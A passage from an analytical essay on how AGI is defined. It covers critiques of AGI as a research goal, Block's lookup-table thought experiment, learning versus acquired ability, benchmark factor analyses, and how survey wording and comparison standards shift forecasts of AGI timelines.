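- Normalized exclusion. People whom AI will affect, experts in other fields and researchers without enormous computing budgets have little say in choosing the goals.

Their argument about bad science depends on a distinction between exploratory research, which looks for patterns, and confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis stated in advance. Suppose a laboratory tries a new model on ten tasks and finds an improvement on three. This is a useful exploratory finding. If the laboratory then reports the three improvements as evidence of progress toward AGI, it seems to have confirmed a hypothesis, but it never said which results would have counted against that hypothesis.

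In place of AGI, they recommend many specific goals, chosen with the help of more disciplines and communities. They suggest that computing power could go to a variety of approaches, and cite the decades in which the field neglected deep learning as a warning against letting one approach crowd out others.

That example supports variety in research, but it is weak evidence against AGI in particular, since the neglect had nothing to do with a fashion for AGI. The same is true of several other problems that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe, such as chasing high scores and testing models on leaked data, which also happen in areas where nobody mentions AGI. They claim only that AGI makes existing problems worse, but they support this with examples and don't compare research aimed at AGI with similar research that isn't.

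They are also skeptical of Chollet's benchmark because, whatever its purpose, researchers and the press can treat it as another high score to chase. The specialized systems that win the ARC competition partly support this worry. But ARC-AGI-3 identified a particular ability that models lacked and gave researchers a way to measure it, which is close to the specificity that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask for.

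They accept that better definitions could avoid some of the traps, and credit Morris and colleagues with bringing disagreements about AGI into the open. But they think the term is too culturally loaded for careful definitions to control how people use it, and that people will keep attaching hopes and fears to it to support their own claims to money and power. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a similar complaint about public policy, saying that the promise of imminent AGI is "tilting the scales" in debates about AI's effects on society.

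If the field needs one overall goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. This goal is at least as vague as AGI and at least as disputed. They consider such disagreement healthy when it happens openly, and note that researchers already have ways to test whether a product meets its users' needs. But those tests apply to particular products, so in practice the field would rely on specific goals rather than the overall one.

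Eryk Salvaggio, one of the sixteen, remained skeptical in 2026. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, he rejected a claim in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived, and in November he still questioned the idea of recursive self-improvement.

### What a vague term can still do

Geoffrey Irving, who works on AI safety, replied in 2026 that a vague term can still indicate a direction. He compared this to driving toward the San Francisco Bay Area. A driver who starts in New York can head west without choosing between Oakland and San Jose, because the ambiguity matters only when the driver gets close.

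This partly answers Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, because people with different goals could still have agreed on the direction of progress while AI was far from reaching any of them. It doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor, because if AGI has no agreed boundary, there is no moment when AI reaches it. Some of OpenAI's leaders now talk about AGI in this looser way. Altman said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when OpenAI released Astra.

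Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses a similar picture to argue for dropping the term. She compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud, which is useful as a landmark from a distance but not from inside. AI's abilities are uneven, so it has already met some people's definitions and is well short of others'. If it had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee and then a person, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. She thinks the term stopped being useful in 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but clearly below human level in most ways.

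Defenders of the term can also point out that a system's generality is visible in what it does, whatever psychologists decide about g. The writer Robin Sloan, quoted by Willison (2026), notes that earlier landmark systems such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold each had one purpose, whereas language models have a vast range of uses. This is a fair reply to Gopnik if "general" only means useful for many things, a weaker sense in which ChatGPT was already general in 2022. It doesn't show that one ability lies behind all those uses.

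Nor does a vague border erase the clear cases. No particular number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, yet some people are plainly bald. In the Nature commentary that Salvaggio rejected, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues ask readers not to let the vagueness of AGI distract them, as Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, puts it. They argue that present systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

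The reply answers the claim that a term without a sharp border is meaningless, since there are clear cases on either side, such as a pocket calculator and a machine that could learn and do everything people can. But baldness varies along roughly one dimension, and Gopnik objects that intelligence doesn't. A system that is far ahead of people in some abilities and far behind in others isn't near a blurry border on a single scale, and people who agree about all the facts may still classify it differently.

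Planners have a more practical reason to keep some name. A government considering pensions, taxes and unemployment insurance needs to discuss a future in which machines can do most work, even if that future arrives gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would change the timetable for such planning but doesn't remove the need for it. The name doesn't have to be AGI, however, and the term's many meanings make it harder to use in legislation. Wang told Scientific American that it would be "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits every definition.

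Toner recommends that people name the specific development they expect to change things and explain why it would. Her examples include fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Another is AI as adaptable as humans, which could cause huge and permanent job losses. This last example is very close to ARC Prize's definition of AGI, so anyone who adopted it would still have to decide how to measure adaptability and which humans to use for comparison.

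## Whether intelligence lies in learning or in ability already acquired

Chollet's definition is based on learning, while the breadth and economic definitions are based on what a system can already do. In people the two usually go together, because an adult who can do many things must have learned to do them. But a machine that can answer anything may have learned nothing, and a newborn child can learn but can do little yet.

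### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block described the machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He starts from a Turing test that lasts an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A team of programmers records every conversation in which one party replies sensibly throughout, perhaps by imagining what somebody's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a remark, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its next sentence. It does the same after each new remark, matching the whole conversation so far.

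This machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to its programmers. Nobody could build it, because if the interrogator chose among 1,000 remarks at each of 30 turns, the table would need 10^90 conversations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But Block is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, so he only needs the machine to be possible in principle. He extends the argument to a robot, whose sense organs, if they have limited resolution, can deliver only finitely many inputs in a given time, so programmers could in principle store a suitable action for each one.

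One objection is that the intelligence of any machine would then belong to its programmers. Block replies that a machine built with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to the parents. He compares the machine in his thought experiment, by contrast, to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

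The machine would even appear to learn. The table would include conversations in which the interrogator explains an invented game and Aunt Bertha learns it after a few mistakes. Within its time limit, the machine could therefore pass a test of learning as easily as a test of knowledge.

Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, against Block, that the machine is disqualified by its linguistic behavior and not its inner processing. If he is right, a definition based on behavior could still work if it specified the right behavior.

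### The newborn, and which verdicts people accept

A newborn can do almost nothing, but within a few years it will learn to walk, talk and understand other people.

| Definition | Block's robot | Newborn child |
|---|---|---|
| Skill acquisition (Chollet) | No credit, since it started with every solution | A high rating, for what it can go on to learn |
| Breadth (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 100% | Close to 0% |
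| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | AGI | Far from AGI |

Chollet would accept the verdict on the robot, because he does not consider a chatbot intelligent if an engineer has written its answer to every possible query. The verdict on the newborn is more awkward for ARC Prize. A machine with a newborn's ability to learn would meet ARC Prize's definition of AGI when it was first switched on, although it might need twenty years of education before it could do a job.

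Supporters of the economic definition can accept both of their verdicts, because an employer pays for work, not for how a worker acquired the ability to do it. Legg and Hutter also said they wouldn't mind a machine that relied on an enormous table.

Supporters of breadth would disagree about whether the robot is an AGI. Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do, so they should count it. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are testing underlying abilities and object to memorized answers, so they would probably want to reject it. But they usually guard against memorization by rephrasing the questions, which wouldn't work here because the robot's table already contains every rephrasing.

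A machine of feasible size can't store an answer to everything, which helps the case for defining intelligence by breadth of ability. If such a machine succeeds over a wide enough range of tasks, it must be working some answers out. How wide the range has to be depends on how much its developers prepared in advance.

### How to count pretraining

Whether a language model counts as an efficient learner depends heavily on how the measurer treats pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text.

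Chollet's ratio of difficulty to information received depends on how pretraining is counted. Suppose pretraining supplies 60% of a task's solution, examples supply another 10%, and the model has to work out the remaining 30%. If pretraining counts as prior knowledge, the ratio is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If the measurer starts with the untrained network, pretraining counts as experience. If the network needed 20 exposures to absorb each useful piece of information in pretraining, its experience is 20 × 0.6 + 0.1, or 12.1, and the ratio falls to about 0.025. If the measurer leaves pretraining out, as the machine's equivalent of evolution and culture, the ratio is 0.3/0.1, or 3, which is about 120 times as high as under the second method.

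Defenders of the last method can point out that people don't start from nothing either, since evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. If pretraining mainly teaches a model how to learn, Chollet should arguably treat it like people's innate learning strategies, which he doesn't correct for. He concedes in a footnote that the line between learning strategies and knowledge is subjective, because knowledge also makes skills easier to acquire.

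But evolution can't have given people much specific knowledge. The human genome would fit in less than 800 megabytes, and none of it describes contract law or Python, both of which are in a model's training text. Children get their culture by listening, watching and reading, which count as experience. The comparison of pretraining with evolution and culture therefore works for any general learning strategies a model gains, but not for the facts and methods it gains with them. Researchers have no agreed way to separate the two inside a trained model.

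### A child's words and a model's words

The organizers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by the start of adolescence. Meta said in 2024 that it had trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 250,000 years to read that much.

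These figures show that developers use far more text than a child needs to become fluent. They don't show that a model needs 100,000 times as much text as a child to learn the same thing, because the model also learns dozens of other languages, programming, medicine and much else. A fair comparison would fix one skill and measure how much text each learner needs to reach it. BabyLM comes closer to this by limiting entrants to 100 million words or fewer. Its organizers reported that the 2023 winners did better on the competition's language tests than models trained on trillions of words. Much of the gap in word counts therefore reflects how much text developers chose to use, at least for basic command of a language.

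Word counts also leave out most of a child's experience. Children see and handle the things people talk about, and adults respond to what children say. Counting all visual input would make the child's total far larger, but blind children also learn to talk, so not all of that extra data can be necessary. Chollet's measure of experience would in principle account for this, but nobody can calculate it for a child or a model.

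### Learning without changing the parameters

A language model can pick up a new task from examples in its input while its parameters stay the same. This is called in-context learning. Suppose a user writes that 3 ∘ 4 = 10, 5 ∘ 1 = 11 and 2 ∘ 2 = 6, and asks for 4 ∘ 3. A model that answers 11 has inferred that the symbol means "double the first number and add the second". The examples affect the answer because each step of the model's calculation depends on everything in its input.

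Chollet's formalism allows two descriptions of a model that adapts during a conversation. In the first, the trained network, with its parameters fixed, is a skill program. Chollet allows skill programs to have a working memory and to adapt to new situations within a task, so the model acquired its skill during training and is now using it. In the second, the model and the record of the conversation together form an intelligent system, which Chollet defines as one that has a state, updates that state after feedback and produces skill programs from it. On this description, the record is the state, and when it grows, the behavior changes and the model has acquired a new skill.

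The second description seems to fit the ∘ example better, since the model couldn't have answered before it saw the user's rule. ARC Prize also uses this description in practice, because it gives credit to models that learn its games while their parameters stay fixed. Chollet's definition doesn't require learning to happen in any particular part of a system.

A more serious doubt is whether the model is learning at all. If a user shows it film reviews labeled "positive" and "negative", it may recognize a familiar task and ignore the labels. An evaluator can check whether it uses the labels by swapping them. If it still labels good reviews "positive", it is relying on what it already knew. Unfamiliar games are a stronger check because the model has less to recognize.

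*Cognitive Training for Language Models* (Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues, March 2026) says that language models still struggle to perform, or quickly learn, tasks they haven't been trained for. The paper offers this as background and doesn't measure it. The description was reasonable at the time but is harder to defend after Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 in September, at least for tasks that take a few minutes to learn.

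### Learning that lasts

Continual learning means acquiring new skills after deployment and keeping them without losing old ones. A new employee remembers on Thursday what a colleague explained on Monday, but a model with fixed parameters needs stored notes to do so.

Notes work well for facts, such as a client's preferred format, but a person can't become a good violinist by rereading notes, and some of a model's skills may be equally hard to write down. The alternative is to keep changing the model's parameters. But the same parameters support many abilities, so training a model on new material can damage what it could do before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

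Hongler and colleagues propose a way for a model to keep discovering useful skills while retaining existing ones. A program generates a series of text games, and the model trains on them one after another. The selection formula favors games that improve the model's play at earlier games (which works against forgetting), teach it something new, raise its scores on outside benchmarks and need little code. They derive this formula from assumptions about what a good series of games should reward, so their argument is mathematical and does not demonstrate that a deployed model can learn this way.

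There is less evidence about lasting learning than about learning within a single session. GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories dates from 2025, and ARC-AGI-3's games are too short to test this. A suitable test would put a system in a job for three months, change some procedures along the way, and compare its mistakes in the first and last weeks. It would also repeat some tasks from before the trial to check that the system hadn't got worse at them.

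Chollet's formula, as written, would not penalize a system that forgot everything between tasks. To keep the mathematics simple, he assumes the system returns to a blank state before each new task, though he says researchers could extend the formula to lifelong learning. The breadth definition gives a tenth of its points to storing memories, and few employees could do their jobs without this ability. In this respect, the definitions based on existing ability demand more learning than Chollet's does.

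### Do the two come apart in benchmark scores?

If models that know more also learn new tasks better, it may not matter much in practice whether a test measures knowledge or learning ability. Some evidence comes from factor analysis, in which researchers look for a small number of underlying quantities, or factors, that would explain the correlations between many models' scores on different benchmarks. Spearman arrived at g in much the same way.

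Two early studies differed on how many factors underlie language models' abilities. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found one strong general factor in a much larger set of models. Later analyses also found a dominant general factor, including Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026).

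| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by the general factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by the first component |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% by the first component |

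The methods differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Some of Zhu's 96 entries are also the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. Still, most of the figures are higher than the 40 to 60% that Krakauer gives as typical for people.

This is consistent with the description of models as jagged. Suppose three models score 30, 60 and 90 on mathematics and 1, 2 and 3 on memory. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, although every model is far better at mathematics. Factor analysis shows whether models that beat others on one test also beat them on another, not whether a model is equally good at both. It also can't detect a weakness that all models share, because a test on which every model scored zero would drop out of the analysis.

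#### The effect of release dates

Part of the general factor arises because older models do badly on everything and newer ones do well. Krakauer estimated each benchmark's trend over time and subtracted it from the scores, which lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment and found that the first factor's share of the variance common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This second drop is very uncertain because there were only 96 entries, and the data are compatible with no drop. A general factor remained after the adjustment in both studies, so improvement over time does not fully explain it.

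The remainder could still be either learning ability or acquired ability. A more efficient learner would do better on every test, but so would an ordinary learner with more training data. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac thought their results fitted achievement better than intelligence, and that they found little evidence of fluid intelligence in the models they studied.

#### One factor or several?

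The number of factors depends partly on the statistical rule for deciding which to keep. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used a common rule that keeps a factor only if it is stronger than random data would produce, which indicated five factors. The same kind of rule indicated only one factor in Zhu's data and at most three in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), where the first factor explained almost 70% of the variance.

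Zhu then hid one benchmark and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks based on paid or agentic work, including GDPval, a single average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. This small advantage reversed with another family of prediction methods, which fitted the data less well. The four benchmarks also did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. So tests of economic work and tests of academic ability rank current models in much the same order.

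Krakauer argues that specialized abilities are developing beneath the general factor. After the general component was subtracted, the 10 correlations between tests averaged −0.24, and 7 of them were negative. That average is weak evidence of specialization, because the five tests contribute almost equally to the general component, so what is left of each model's five scores must add up to about zero. A model that is above its own general level on one test has to be below it on others, which pushes the average correlation toward −0.25 whatever the models are like. The correlations that stayed positive, between competition mathematics and graduate-level science and between school arithmetic and coding, are more informative. Among models released from September 2024 onward, the first component explained only 64% of the variance. Krakauer links this to a possible split between searching for answers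 and recalling them, but the group included only four models.

#### Where new tasks and knowledge diverge

These analyses provide little evidence about learning, because their tests consist mostly of knowledge, mathematics, coding and office work, which developers can prepare for. On the first set of ARC puzzles, which are meant to be unfamiliar, broad knowledge was neither necessary nor sufficient for doing well. GPT-4o had far more knowledge than most people but solved few of the puzzles, while Cognizant's tiny model, which had no knowledge of anything else, solved most of the public ones.

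Inkling 2 Small scored high on the earlier versions of ARC-AGI but very low on ARC-AGI-3. This suggests that success on one kind of unfamiliar task does not reliably indicate a general ability to learn, which is a problem for any test of the skill-acquisition definition that uses a single format.

### Evidence that would favor each side

Everyone agrees about what Block's robot and a newborn can do, so no experiment can decide whether either is intelligent. Experiments could still show whether the distinction between learning and already acquired ability matters for real systems.

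Zhu recommends checking whether any new benchmark forms its own factor after an adjustment for release dates, and whether several factors predict its scores better than one general average. Researchers could apply both checks to a varied set of learning tests, including games, invented languages and unfamiliar software. They would also need a measure from outside the benchmarks, such as the three-month job trial. Comparing models released at about the same time would keep general progress from distorting the result.

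The case for the skill-acquisition definition would be stronger if the learning tests formed a separate factor and if, among models with equal knowledge, the better learners performed clearly better by the third month. Tests of existing ability would then be missing something employers and planners need to know.

The view that intelligence lies in ability already acquired would gain support if scores on learning tests did not improve predictions of performance at work based on broad ability. This could be because training on enough different tasks also produces good learners, or because most work contains little that is new to a system trained on the written record. If the first explanation is right, the system should also do well at a job that did not exist when it was trained, whereas under the second it may not.

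The answer may also vary between jobs. A patent translator can use the same skills for years, while someone who handles complaints about a new product has to learn its faults as customers find them. If learning scores predicted success only in the second kind of job, they would be of little use to an employer hiring for the first.

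## Which humans, under what conditions, and how the answer moves forecasts

Two people who accept the same definition of AGI can still disagree about whether a machine meets it. One might compare the machine with the median worker and let a colleague correct its mistakes, while the other compares it with the best specialist and allows no help. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* calls such choices the hidden parameters of a definition and argues that they largely determine whether a machine counts as AGI.

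### Which people

Suppose a machine translates contracts and gets 94% of the clauses right. The median adult can't translate them. The median professional translator gets 92% right, the best one gets 98%, and a team of translators and lawyers given a week gets nearly everything right. The machine is better than the median adult and the median professional, but worse than the best translator and the team.

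Survey designers have used several of these comparisons. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked experts about a machine that could do most professions at least as well as a typical human. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that compared AI with the median person paid to do each task. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets the standard at the 90th percentile of professionals. The most demanding comparison is with all of humanity. Fortune (2026) reported talk at the World Economic Forum in Davos of AI "smarter than all humans combined."

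The year of the comparison matters too. The 2019 survey fixed human performance at its level that year, and the Forecasting Research Institute uses 2025. Without a fixed year, the standard rises as people start working with AI. For example, a machine that scores 94% and beats the median professional translator would no longer do so if translators with an AI assistant reached 97%.

### How often the machine has to succeed

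METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more at a 50% success rate, but only 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80%.

A model that succeeds half the time is useful to a programmer who can rerun it whenever its code fails a test, but much less useful in work where mistakes are found only later. Someone who does 20 tasks a month would get ten wrong a month at a 50% success rate, four a month at 80%, and one every five months at 99%.

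The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a system to outperform professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in each occupation, but leaves unclear how reliably it must do each task. One system might do nine kinds of task perfectly and always fail at the tenth, while another might do all ten but fail one time in ten at each. The first meets the requirement. The second may or may not, depending on whether its typical result or its failures count. An employer could give the first system's tenth task to a person, but would need someone to check everything the second system did.

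In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that AI's reliability in real work is growing more slowly than benchmarks imply. He says the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He thinks benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because their designers need results that a program can mark as right or wrong.

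### Tools and supervision

Some surveys ask about "unaided machines", which rules out help from people but not from other software. Musser notes that language models can use outside programs to cover their weak spots. The software around a model can change its results a great deal, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. An evaluator also has to decide whether the people in the comparison get a calculator, a search engine or an AI model.

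A machine that needs supervision can be useful without being autonomous. Suppose an insurer's machine drafts 100 letters, ten of which contain mistakes. A clerk spends two minutes checking each letter and another eight correcting each faulty one, or 280 minutes in all. Writing the letters from scratch would have taken ten minutes each, or 1,000 minutes. The machine has saved 72% of the clerk's time, but on a strict reading of "unaided" it has automated none of the work, because the clerk still checks every letter.

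### Cost and speed

The surveys also differ on cost. AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers, asks about machines that work "more cheaply" than people. The Forecasting Research Institute allows a system to cost up to five times as much to run as equivalent human labor. If a person charges $100 for a report and a machine produces a better one for $300, the machine meets the Forecasting Research Institute's condition but not AI Impacts'.

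Neither definition mentions speed. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could have done himself, so for him the extra speed was a convenience. For an interpreter at a live meeting, however, speed is part of the required ability, because even a perfect translation is useless if it arrives the next day.

### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

Limits of time and memory were also behind a public argument in December 2025 about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" (The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He argued that human intelligence is highly specialized, a point he and his co-authors repeated when they later proposed superhuman adaptable intelligence. People play chess badly, for example, because they don't have enough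 memory to search through many lines of play. He had objected to the name AGI for the same reason in an earlier talk in Paris, where he said that Meta preferred "advanced machine intelligence" (Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*).

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but said a general system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In his view, brains and current AI models are approximately Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. He granted that Magnus Carlsen may not play chess perfectly, but found it amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess and everything "from science to 747s".

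LeCun replied that he objected to using "general" to mean human-level, and again pointed to the limits on human efficiency, according to Particle.news' *Musk Backs Hassabis in Public Clash With LeCun Over 'General Intelligence'*.

Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis is about the word "general". Hassabis means that people could learn anything computable if they had unlimited resources. LeCun objects that, with the resources they have, people aren't good at every kind of problem. Hassabis doesn't claim that they are, so both can be right.

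Hassabis and LeCun's substantive disagreement is about how much an ability in principle should count. With unlimited time and paper, a person could carry out Deep Blue's program by hand. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second, so a person checking one position a second would need more than six years to match one second of its play. That delay doesn't matter under Hassabis's theoretical standard, but it is central to LeCun's argument.

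Hassabis's standard is also very easy to meet. A laptop with unlimited extra memory, running a program that tries every possible explanation of its data, could in theory learn anything computable too, but few people would call it an AGI. His examples of chess and aircraft are more persuasive because people actually produced them. But they took many people many generations, so they are better evidence about humanity as a whole than about one person's brain. A direct test of human generality would measure how quickly people's performance falls as tasks become less like the ones they evolved to handle.

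LeCun and Hassabis also disagreed about the prospects for AGI, though less than their argument suggests. LeCun called predictions of AGI within a year or two "completely delusional". A month later, in separate remarks at Davos, both said that today's language models were not a path to human-level intelligence. Hassabis described current systems as "nowhere near" it but gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, according to Fortune. Legg, his colleague at Google DeepMind, had said in December that "minimal AGI" could arrive as early as 2028. Legg meant agents that can handle many human cognitive tasks, a lower standard than matching people at all of them. He and Hassabis could therefore give different dates without disagreeing about how fast AI is improving.

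### Every task or every occupation

The AI Impacts surveys show how much a forecast date can depend on the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In autumn 2023, some of them estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, and others estimated the date of "full automation of labor".

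High-level machine intelligence meant that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor meant that for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, respondents were supposed to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to judge feasibility rather than adoption.

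The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines that can do every task by 2047, and a 50% chance of full automation of labor by 2116. The dates for a 10% chance were much closer together, at 2027 and 2037.

This is odd, because an occupation consists largely of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see why any occupation would take another 69 years to automate. The gap also appeared in the first survey, in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that respondents put machines that can do every task 45 years away and full automation of labor 122 years away.

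Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities:

- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption.
- Before estimating the date of full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder.
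- Respondents may have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task.
- They may have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

The survey contains some evidence against the explanation based on physical work. When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics, followed by the sciences. However, they had just answered a question about AI researchers, which may have made them think of computing jobs.

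AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, but the 1,580 researchers in the analysis had answered in December 2024, before any of the models of 2025 and 2026 were released. Their forecast for machines that can do every task had moved to 2042, and their forecast for the automation of all occupations to 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The gap between the two forecasts had narrowed to 56 years. AI Impacts warns that the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the survey draws on.

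### Other questions, other dates

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). In April and May 2026, it asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, within the limits on tasks and cost described above. A footnote in the same post instead gives a higher standard of "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

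The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming it would, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The condition makes these dates earlier than an unconditional forecast would be. Someone who held the median expert's views would give only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, since half of 80% is 40%. Their overall probability would reach 50% in roughly 2057 or 2058, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. The panel also has to recognize the system, so the date could be later than the release of the first qualifying system.

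Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has two questions that replace a general description with a list of tests. The question on "weakly general" AI asks for a single system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize
- answer at least 90% of a set of questions that depend on working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the math section of the SAT, a US college admission test
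- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play

To meet the stricter question's criteria, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, score highly on exams in a wide range of subjects, and solve 90% of a set of job-interview programming problems on the first try. It must also control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. Forecasters on the site have generally expected the weaker system several years before the stronger one. Both questions are easier to settle than one about all occupations, but a system could pass every test on either list and still be unable to do most jobs.

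The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026 and used a much looser definition. It asked about a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. 22.3% said that such a system already existed, 24.3% expected one within two years, and 19.4% expected one in three to five years (Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*). The median answer falls in the last of these groups, or roughly 2029 to 2031.

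| Definition | Respondents | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Most professions, as well as a typical human | AI experts, survey first published in 2014 | 2040–2050 |
| Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |
| Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
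| Every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |
| Every mainly non-physical occupation, better than the 90th-percentile professional | AI experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| The same | Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| A wide range of intellectual tasks, as well as a well-trained person | AI researchers, October 2026 | About 2029–2031 (median answer) |

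### How much of the spread is wording

The 69-year gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations is the clearest evidence about the effect of wording. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of researchers can't plausibly explain the gap. Something in the questions must have caused it, which could include their instructions and whatever respondents had to think about first. The definitions themselves may not be the cause, since both seem to describe almost the same event.

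The format of a question affects forecasts even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts gave half of its respondents a probability, such as 50%, and asked for the year. It gave the other half a year and asked for the probability. In 2023, answers to the first format put machines that can do every task 17 years away, and answers to the second put them 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

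The forecast also depends on how researchers process the answers, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* They have to fit a curve to each person's few estimates and then combine the curves, which Grace and colleagues did by averaging them. Suppose one forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive by 2040 and two others give it a 40% chance. The average probability is 60%, so the combined forecast passes 50% before 2040, although two of the three forecasters think AGI will probably take longer.

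The effect of the survey date is easier to isolate because AI Impacts has kept its wording almost unchanged. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast for every task moved only from 2061 to 2060. It then moved 13 years earlier in one year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. Grace and colleagues recruited from more venues in 2023 but found that this had no notable effect on opinion. Further revisions seem likely because, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, AI's benchmark results have outpaced most panelists' short-term expectations.

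Different groups can also give different answers to the same question. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines that can do every task to arrive 11 years earlier than the other researchers did. But experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel differed by only three years on when AGI would arrive.

People in the same group disagree even about a precisely defined event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of the experts on the panel gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous math problems, by 2040. Another quarter gave it only 30%. Both groups answered the same question at about the same time, so their beliefs about AI must account for most of the difference.

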